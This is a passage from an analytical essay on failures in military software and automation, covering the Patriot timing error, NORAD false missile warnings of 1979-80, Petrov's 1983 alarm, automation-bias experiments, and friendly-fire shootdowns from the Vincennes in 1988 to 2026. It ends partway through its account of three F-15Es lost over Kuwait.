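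The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February its Patriot office received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews did not run their systems that long, but they corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. Restarting the computer would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock.

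*Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016) reports that the tapes with the new software reached Riyadh on 24 February but did not have the highest delivery priority. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Army officials attributed the delay to the time it took to arrange transport in a war.

Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, because the Army understood the fault and had a remedy. He also says that a better culture and structure within the Army could not have prevented it, because the underlying problem was the gap between the Patriot's users and its developers. This second claim goes too far, because a more careful organisation could have told every crew to restart the system twice a day, even with the faulty software. Army officials could have used simple proportion to work out a limit of about twenty hours from the Israeli figure, but they never did.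 American commanders also refused to attach data recorders for fear of shutting the system down, while the Israelis used them and found the fault.

Nobody can be certain that a restart or the new software would have saved the 28 soldiers. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) reported that Army investigators considered the software fault only the most likely explanation. The battery had no recorder that could have confirmed the cause. Skeel also reports serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

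### How much four cases can prove

Ding deliberately chose accidents that other writers had explained through complexity or poor training. That makes them a fair test of whether procurement adds anything to those explanations, and the McCain's controls suggest that it does. The cases can't show how often procurement is the main cause, because all four are American and Ding does not compare his three accidents with waterfall projects that produced safe systems.

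This comparison matters because the waterfall model was so common. If 19 out of 20 military software projects used it and it had no effect on safety, three accidents chosen at random would still all involve waterfall software about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³). Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who traces an accident back far enough will find a design decision that could have gone differently.

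Faster updating, the remedy Ding favours, can also introduce faults, as it did in the Patriot, whose software the Army changed six times during the conflict. If one update in fifty introduces a serious fault, six updates have about an 11 per cent chance of introducing at least one. Kessel Run reduced this risk by trying its changes in a test copy first. The only endurance test of the Patriot that the GAO mentions is among the steps officials had taken by September 1991, months after the war.

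### Learned components

Designers of military AI face a further difficulty, because a learned component gets its behaviour from training. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, explains that engineers can learn little about whether such a component is safe from reviewing its code. A tiny change in its input can greatly change its output. An enemy can craft inputs that exploit this weakness, and these often work on several networks trained on different data, so adding a second network as a check may provide less protection than it seems to.

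The committee nevertheless found that the assurance practices used for human-written software also apply to software that includes AI. That is reasonable as a minimum, but the committee itself says code review can't supply the evidence that a learned component most needs. STPA can still help, because engineers can decide, without understanding how a component works, what it must never be allowed to do. In the drone, ordinary software could calculate the landing point and block the release, whatever target a learned system had picked. The block would still depend on correct navigation data and the right map.

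The committee declined to recommend how defence programmes should use AI, because the technology was changing too quickly, and asked the Pentagon to sponsor another study. It also warned about AI tools that write code, citing research that found security weaknesses in about 40 per cent of the code generated by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Coding tools have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is probably out of date. But better tools do not fix mistakes in the requirements. If the drone's specification covers only the aircraft's position, even a perfect programmer, human or machine, will write software that lets the bomb land outside the area.

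The same tools might help with requirements, though. The committee suggests that people could describe a system in plain language, have AI build a rough version, and use it to find out what they really need. Relying on the rough version would be "irresponsible and ineffective", but a drone operator who tried one might notice, before anyone had signed a contract, that the bomb landed outside the boundary.

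## Do added safeguards reduce the risk? The record of nuclear warning and command

The United States has used radar to watch for missile attacks since 1960, and has since added satellites, computers, backup channels and formal reviews. Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false warning in that time. People disagree about how much the added safeguards contributed to this, partly because some of the worst false alarms began in equipment or procedures meant to make the system more reliable.

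### How a warning reaches the president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators who investigated false alarms, describes how the system worked. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's flame soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile some minutes later. A natural source of heat might cause a false satellite detection, but it would not appear as a moving object on radar. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast would take much less time.

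The information went to four command posts. They included NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. If something looked suspicious, duty officers held a "missile display conference" by telephone. A "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers, who could start moving aircraft out of danger. A "missile attack conference" would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each had taken place:

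| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers were therefore considering a possible threat about twice a week. The first threat assessment conference took place on 3 October 1979, when a radar on the West Coast indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening to the call as military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He heard NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained. The officer in charge considered alerting Brzezinski and the defense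 secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Technicians were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation had somehow passed into the live warning display. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.

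In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for Carter to read. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that something was wrong. They received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers, and the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting nothing. Brown wrote that the officers had established in less than six minutes that the attack was false. *November 9, 1979*, a note on an air force history site, gives the time as eight minutes.

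By then ten fighters had taken off. The aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, but he was not on board. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown had much better access to the facts, although he had a reason to play the incident down.

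Brown assured Carter that a new rule had eliminated the possibility of a repeat, because under it nobody could connect the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. Four months later, similar errors occurred on two consecutive days. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), on 5 March a computer at a radar site still under test matched a simulated missile to a real target. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent out test data as real. The new rule did not prevent these errors, but it limited their consequences. A general was supervising each test, and all the participants in the second had received 72 hours' notice, so they recognised the errors at once and no forces reacted.

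The lasting remedy was a separate test centre in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the November alarm, and officials had refused for lack of funds. After the alarm, they approved the test centre in less than two months, although such approvals normally took 12 to 18 months.

This supports the view that purchasing decisions set up many accidents in advance, though the investigators disagreed about how much procurement was to blame. Hart and Goldwater complained that NORAD had to buy its computers under the same rules as the military payroll office. GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms, and blamed faulty procedures and a lack of software checks. But GAO did not count the refusal to pay for a test computer as a procurement failure, even though the simulation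 would probably have run somewhere else without that refusal.

### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, whose screens showed no attack. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines so that they could take off before missiles destroyed the aircraft on the ground. The display went blank, then showed land-based missiles. Soon afterwards, the Pentagon's display showed a different attack.

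The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD constantly transmitted a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff couldn't see this because they had no display of what they were sending.

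The false alarm therefore depended on a safeguard, the constant test of the lines. If the test message had not looked like an attack warning, the same fault would have produced only a garbled line check. However, another safeguard exposed the error by letting officers compare NORAD's message with data straight from the sensors, which showed no missiles. They also noticed that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from one command post to another. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the warning was false.

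NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error returned on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers handled this false warning without a threat assessment conference.

Engineers changed the line check to an ordinary test message, added software to detect corrupted messages and gave NORAD a display of its outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to check NORAD's data against the sensors, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. These repairs removed the particular path the fault had taken, but they did not end false alarms. GAO told Congress in 1985 that false events "have not stopped" and that NORAD's computers and those at other command posts still processed the data differently.

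Sources disagree about which of these alarms woke Brzezinski. The former defence secretary Robert Gates recounts in his memoirs that Odom telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates the story to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm came at about the right hour and a chip inserting 2s could easily have produced 2,200.

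### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is harder to reconstruct, because much of the story comes from interviews Stanislav Petrov gave years later. He was the duty officer at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new satellite system. Shortly after midnight, the system reported at its highest confidence level that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more.

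The missiles would have taken about half an hour to arrive, and Soviet leaders would have needed most of that time to decide and act. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, because a missile has to rise above the horizon before they can detect it. Petrov had only minutes to decide what to report. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, and the radars later detected no missiles.

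Soviet investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with the satellite's view of American missile fields. Engineers reportedly revised the software and added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit.

In the American alarms, officers could check independent sensors within a minute or so. Petrov had only his judgement until any missiles came within radar range, and the political situation made a real attack more believable. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet officials feared that the West would use a NATO exercise that autumn as cover for a first strike. An officer who shared that fear might have passed the warning to his superiors, but they could still have waited for the radars, so it does not follow that Petrov alone prevented a war.

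### Sagan's study and the Thule crash

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used American nuclear command to test Perrow's theory against high reliability theory. He compared each theory's predictions with declassified documents and interviews about the Cuban missile crisis, the Thule bomber crash and the alarms of 1979 and 1980. He chose a hard case for Perrow's theory, because nuclear commanders had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes, and there had been no accidental war.

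Sagan found many more near misses than the official history suggested. One took place on 28 October 1962, as the Cuban crisis was ending. Radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape of a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They confused the two and reported a missile heading for Florida. The predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. NORAD again mistook test data for an attack 17 years later.

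The Thule crash is his clearest example of a safeguard that could have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. The radar at Thule in Greenland would have been among the first to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If contact was lost, commanders would not know whether a Soviet attack had destroyed the radar or a communications line had failed. Strategic Air Command therefore kept a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs in the air nearby, so that its crew could look and report.

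On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin, and all but one of the crew bailed out and survived. The aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosive in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan asked what commanders would have seen if the bomber had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had detonated near the base. They would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft whose crew was supposed to tell them why. A nuclear explosion would also have set off the air force's detection sensors. A single burning aircraft would therefore have produced several signs of a Soviet attack at once.

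The bomb design made a nuclear explosion improbable, and a crash that destroyed only the radar would have left other warning sites working and showing no attack. Sagan's argument doesn't depend on the chance being high. The planners who sent a nuclear-armed bomber to watch the radar do not seem to have considered the risk, although an unarmed aircraft could have done the same job.

### Why near misses teach less than they could

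Sagan gave several reasons why organisations often don't learn from near misses, although high reliability theorists expect them to. The cause of a near miss may be unclear, and leaders prefer an explanation that does not reflect badly on them. People who expect punishment may leave things out of their reports. Secrecy also keeps one unit from learning about another's mistakes.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit this account. Officials blamed the November 1979 alarm on human error, telling reporters that someone had loaded the wrong tape. But NORAD could not reproduce the failure, and its commander, General James Hartinger, wrote in March 1980 that he was not sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. American diplomats also told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, which had not happened.

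Blaming a cheap chip meant that nobody had to ask why one chip could trigger a false warning of attack. The diagnosis was also less certain than it sounded. In July 1980, Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

Hart and Goldwater found a more basic problem. NORAD's spokesmen thought that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record before June 1980, so the organisation couldn't learn from these near misses.

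Still, the military learned something, since it launched no fighters during the June alarms and its repairs addressed the specific faults. Sagan criticizes it for repairing each fault separately and seldom questioning a design in which test data and live warnings shared the same computers.

### Did the safeguards work?

Brown and Senators Hart and Goldwater thought that added safeguards had reduced the risk. Brown told Carter that "the system corrects errors" before they spread dangerously. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, since people had judged the data correctly and could have stopped the process at several later stages. The facts support much of this. Starting a bomber's engines does not send it to attack, and in each American alarm the sensors contradicted the display, officers noticed quickly, and nobody called the president into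 a conference.

Sagan replied that the outcome also depended on circumstances that nobody controlled. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles during one of the alarms, the satellites would have detected real launches, which would have seemed to confirm the alarm. Such a coincidence was unlikely but not far-fetched. On 15 March 1980, between the two sets of alarms, a Soviet submarine launched four missiles in an exercise, and the track of one of them set off a threat assessment conference. In a serious crisis, officers might also have been more willing to believe the alarms.

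The margin of safety looks smaller for two other reasons. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that American war plans in the late 1970s came to include launching missiles before the enemy's had landed, which left leaders less time to wait for confirmation. Precautions on one side can also alarm the other. Soviet officers might have seen American bombers starting their engines and alerted their own forces in response. When journalists asked in 1980 whether this could start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official said only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

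False alarms also threaten officers' ability to recognise a real attack. Senators Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the June data as false. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. The senators asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack that began during such confusion, but had no answer.

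On balance, the safeguards that gave officers information from a separate source worked in 1979 and 1980. Officers noticed within a minute that the satellites showed nothing, and luck is a poor explanation for that. But several of the alarms began in tests, line checks and backup arrangements that used the same equipment or channels as real warnings. Added safeguards reduced the danger when they were separate from what they checked.

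### What years without a catastrophe can show

If the yearly chance *p* of a nuclear launch caused by a false warning is constant, the chance of no such launch in the 66 years from 1960 to 2026 is (1 − *p*)^66. The table shows this chance for different values of *p*, and what the same risk would mean for the next half-century.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 66 years without a launch | Chance of at least one in the next 50 years |
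|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 5% |
| 1% | 52% | 39% |
| 3% | 13% | 78% |
| 5% | 3% | 92% |

The clean record rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a yearly risk above about 4.4 per cent, or one in 23. It is weak evidence on whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Someone who began by thinking those two equally likely should now put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of the lower figure. Yet future generations would face a large chance of disaster at the higher figure and a fairly small one at the lower.

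The risk has not been constant, since it rises in a crisis and changes with the technology. A quiet decade is therefore weak evidence about the risk during a week like the one in October 1962. The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a false warning had led to the worst kind of nuclear war, there might be few people left to study the record, so anyone able to study it is more likely to find that no such war has happened.

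Near misses provide more data, but too little to show that the risk is low. There were four threat assessment conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly three a year. To keep the yearly risk below one in a thousand, each would need to have had less than about a one-in-2,700 chance of ending in a launch. Taken alone, four safe outcomes rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above 53 per cent. Confidence in a lower figure requires knowing what stood between the alarm and a launch, and whether one cause could have removed several of those barriers together.

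### AI in nuclear warning

Computers have helped process warning data for decades, mostly by following rules that people wrote. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that more automation could make nuclear operations safer if governments use it well. It could process information faster, give leaders more time to decide and carry out their orders more reliably. If governments use it badly, it could make warning systems harder to understand and encourage officers to give up their own judgement in a crisis.

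The authors mostly meant rule-based automation. They judged learned systems too immature for nuclear operations without human control, because an enemy could fool them with crafted inputs or corrupt their training data. AI has improved greatly since 2019, but the old alarms suggest which of its problems will last.

A computer could have caught the June 1980 error almost immediately by comparing NORAD's message with the sensor data. This check needs only a simple rule, and engineers added similar ones without AI. A learned system might have been more useful in 1983. Trained on years of satellite images, it could have learned to tell sunlight on clouds from a rocket's flame. But if those images did not include the unusual alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that caused the Soviet system's false alarm, it might have made the same mistake with equal confidence.

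The false alarm of November 1979, caused by a simulated attack, would be the hardest case for a trained warning system. Engineers can train a system to recognise single launches from real missile tests, but nobody has recordings of a mass nuclear attack, so they would have to use simulations. The system might well then mistake a simulated attack for a real one.

Horowitz and colleagues expect the countries that most fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike to accept the greatest risks from automation. Perimeter, a semi-automatic system that the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s, provides some support for this. It could let a few officers in a bunker pass on launch orders if nuclear weapons were exploding and the leadership had stopped communicating. It was meant to guarantee retaliation, but it also reduced the number of people who could stop a mistake.

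Even if AI only advises the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons, it could weaken the safeguard that worked best in 1979 and 1980. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but those humans may have little to go on except the machine's advice. Suppose a program reviews about 98 possible threats a year, the rate at which NORAD's officers considered them in 1979 and 1980. If it never misses a real attack and wrongly classifies one false alarm in a thousand as an attack, it will still report a false attack about once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, only about one in a hundred of the program's attack warnings will be real.

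Suppose that an officer checks each of those warnings against a radar that has the same error rate and fails independently. When both show an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 91 per cent. But if the program has already combined the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the officer has no independent check left.

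## Can crews catch the errors of automated air defences?

An air-defence crew may have less than a minute and only one set of screens to catch an error, whereas the officers who recognised the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 had several minutes and a second source of data. Modern air defences detect and track aircraft automatically, and many also suggest what each one is. Armed forces rely on the crew to understand what the system shows and to notice when it is wrong. This arrangement failed in 1988, 2003 and 2024, when American air defences shot down an airliner, a British jet and two American fighters.

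### Why supervising a machine is hard

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave operators the parts that designers don't know how to automate. Operators must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both tasks harder.

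People are poor at watching a screen on which little happens. Bainbridge cited research in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Skills also fade without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a machine may be close to a beginner when it fails. Something unusual has probably happened by then, so he needs more skill than the routine work demanded. He also has to work out what is happening, while someone doing the job by hand would already know.

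A person also can't check a fast computer's decision step by step. Operators can't recalculate a radar track in their heads, so they can only judge whether the result looks plausible. Bainbridge's last irony was that the more reliable a system is, the less practice its operators get at handling failures, and the more their employer has to spend on training them. Automation may therefore increase an armed force's need for skilled people, even if the force bought it to save on them.

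Suppose an air-defence system mislabels one track in 10,000 and an operator sees 20 tracks a day. He will see a wrong label about once in 500 days, and has about a 70 per cent chance of finishing a six-month deployment without seeing one. He learns from experience to trust the system, and on any given day he is almost certainly right to do so. He can practise on simulated errors, but only if exercises include them.

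### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. People may miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or they may follow the machine's instruction even when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Students flew a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that alerted them when something needed their attention. The aid was usually right, but the students also had gauges that were always accurate.

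When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although independent gauges in plain view contradicted it. Many of them had stopped looking at the gauges.

In a follow-up study, the same researchers and a colleague found that two people working together made about as many of these errors as one person alone. This casts doubt on counting a second operator as a second safeguard, as armed forces often do. Professional pilots in a NASA flight simulator shut down a healthy engine after a false fire message, and many later remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

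Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, varies with how much people know about AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice that the researchers attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on how hard the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as competent or well tested.

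This suggests that a short introductory course on AI could make an operator worse at supervising it, although the experiment did not test one. The participants were civilians, and they weren't under attack.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tried to make the stakes feel more real in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They briefly showed participants images of targets marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to decide from memory whether a simulated drone should fire at one of the targets. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in roughly 60 to 70 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points.

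Experts resist bad advice better, but not reliably. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists advice that supposedly came from AI. The very experienced ones rated 82 per cent of the scans correctly when the advice was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Air-defence crews may do better or worse than the radiologists, who were in no danger and could look at each scan for as long as they liked. The experiments are good evidence that the bias is common and that a second person or a second gauge does not necessarily remove it, but they don't measure how often a trained crew will fire at the wrong aircraft.

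### A climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes shot the airliner down seven minutes later. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, according to a review by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

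Rogers had other things to deal with. One of his guns had jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots had tilted the ship. An Iranian patrol aircraft was flying where it could have guided an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and American intelligence had warned of an unusual assault that weekend.

A sailor identified the airliner as an F-14 after the ship's identification equipment registered a military code that the airliner was not sending. He had set the equipment to query aircraft at the distance of the airport, Bandar Abbas. Unless he adjusted the setting by hand as the airliner flew away, he was still querying aircraft at the airport. Atmospheric conditions carried signals unusually far that day, so he may have picked up a reply from another aircraft. Snopes reports that the ship's consoles all showed a code that civil and military aircraft share, and none showed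 the military one. One officer suggested that the contact might be an airliner, but nobody else in the combat centre questioned the F-14 identification.

Then, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, another sailor reported that it was descending. It was actually climbing, and the ship's Aegis computer system had recorded this correctly. Three other people on watch also believed it was descending, though investigators could not tell whether they had decided this independently.

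Rogers wanted to act before the aircraft came within 10 miles. It was closing at five to six miles a minute, so he had between 20 seconds and a minute to check the report. Investigators estimated that he decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after hearing it. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

Radars on two nearby frigates, the Sides and the Montgomery, showed the airliner flying level or rising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*. Rogers had tactical command of both ships at the time. But their correct readings could help him only if somebody passed them on within seconds and he believed them over his own crew.

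The crew's mistaken picture of the aircraft persisted after the battle. In his first public account, Crowe said it was diving, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and outside the usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found it had been climbing, flying below that speed and inside the corridor.

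The machine's data were right and the crew would have done better to trust them, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that Fogarty blamed the misreadings on the stress of combat, which the crew had first experienced that morning. Danger and expectation probably shaped what they saw, much as the pilots in the simulator remembered signs of a fire that was not there.

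Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he recommended redesigning the large display in front of the captain to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. After visiting a mock-up of the combat centre, he added that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from everything else. His complaint shows that a reliable system can still be unsafe, since a frightened crew can get the wrong idea even when a sensor reports the right height.

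However, Crowe doubted that the altitude error decided the matter, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. This one had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe had reason to defend the Navy, and he placed most of the blame on Iran. Even so, his argument shows a limit to what better displays can do. Rogers was treating any unidentified aircraft on that course as hostile until somebody proved otherwise, and nobody could do so in the time he had. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis gives a crew extra time by detecting aircraft at long range, but that a ship fighting close to an airport loses much of this advantage.

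### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot batteries in Iraq showed the danger of concluding from the Vincennes that crews should trust their machines more. In March 2003, one of them destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, the type that homes in on radars, and the crew accepted the classification and fired in self-defence.

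The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The crew queried the Tornado's identification equipment and got no reply. The board thought the equipment had probably lost power. Another identification mode might have worked, but the battery lacked the codes for it. The crew could reach battalion headquarters and other units through a relay at another battery, but lacked the widest picture of the airspace.

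The crew had about a minute to catch the mistake. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, not on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. In Bainbridge's terms, the Army had expected them to catch a rare mistake without giving them practice at doing so.

The shooting down of the US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre says the battery fired by itself. If so, the crew could not veto the launch because they didn't know it was about to happen. According to the Center for Naval Analyses, an operator approved the launch, which would mean that the system did wait for human approval but the operator gave it without checking anything.

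Between these two shootings, an American F-16 pilot made the opposite mistake. A Patriot radar had locked onto his aircraft, and he fired a missile at the radar, apparently taking it for an enemy one. Nobody was hurt. Automatic warnings can therefore lead both pilots and air defence crews to fire on their own side.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This policy made sense for the heavy missile attack the Army expected, because a crew that stopped to question every warning might let a real missile through. Soldiers had already died at Dhahran in 1991 when a battery failed to fire. The policy became dangerous when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles, because anything the system misidentified was then far more likely to be a friendly aircraft.

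### The Gettysburg and its missing replies

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets that were about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken them for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking the ships. The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises its main findings, which were too little training with the carrier's group, poor cohesion across the group, and a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser.

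The Gettysburg directed air defence for the group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had returned to the Red Sea three days earlier and took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The Houthis answered those strikes sooner than the crew expected. Air Force Times adds that commanders then sent some of the returning strike jets to hunt drones, which surprised the captain enough that he called his superiors to object.

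TWZ, Air Force Times and The Washington Times (2025) between them describe problems with almost every means the crew had of telling friend from enemy:

| Means of identification | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Link 16, a data network that shares positions among ships and aircraft | Repeated failures over several weeks, and an outage of about three hours that evening |
| Identification friend or foe equipment | Out-of-date replies on the display, missing replies in one coded mode, and replies not matched to the tracks that ships shared |
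| The cruiser's main radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, because the ship's helicopter was landing |
| The radar aircraft overhead | Trouble with its own radar |
| The crew's knowledge of the flying plan | Observers believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed |
| The people on watch | A new team had just taken over and did not know about the identification fault |

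The fault in the identification equipment mattered so much because a contact that gives no reply looks the same on the screen whether or not the equipment is working, but is much less likely to be a missile if the equipment has failed. Suppose that there are ten friendly jets near a ship for every enemy missile, that a missile never gives a valid reply, and that a friendly jet fails to give one once in a hundred queries. If the equipment works, a contact without a reply has about a 91 per cent chance of being a missile. If the equipment has stopped displaying replies altogether, the chance is only about 9 per cent, the same as before anyone queried the contact.

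The new watch team's conclusion was therefore reasonable, but it rested on what investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that the data link and the identification equipment were working. The system tagged the jets as unknown, and the crew took the lack of a friendly reply as a sign of danger. AP reports that the investigators faulted the team for poor training and for "overly relying on technology".

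The two crew members of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them, ejected shortly before it hit, and survived. The pilot of the second jet accelerated, and the crew said that the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them. AP reports that the ship stopped this missile just before impact, while The Washington Times says that the missile deactivated. Around this time a voice on the radio called "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, which was longer than the human supervisors had taken to make the mistake.

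The investigators blamed the captain most. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him, which included several signs that the jets were friendly. He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. He left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour, and the public report does not say whether the Navy removed him for what happened.

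The Navy condemned the Gettysburg's captain in 2025, although his equipment had been failing for weeks. In 1988 Crowe had excused the captain of the Vincennes, whose sensors had worked, on the ground that a commander in battle has to rely on what his team tells him. The Gettysburg's crew had more evidence that their targets were friendly, so the harsher judgement may be fair. But the difference also supports Perrow's warning that blame depends partly on who is investigating and what they would have to change if they blamed something else.

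Other officers accepted some of the responsibility, including the fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group. A Navy official told reporters that the identification fault existed "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. It has not published evidence that these measures would have stopped the crew from firing.

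### Three American fighters over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, during the American war against Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake, which suggested a missile battery on the ground. The Wall Street Journal then reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had hit all three jets with three missiles, according to Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026).

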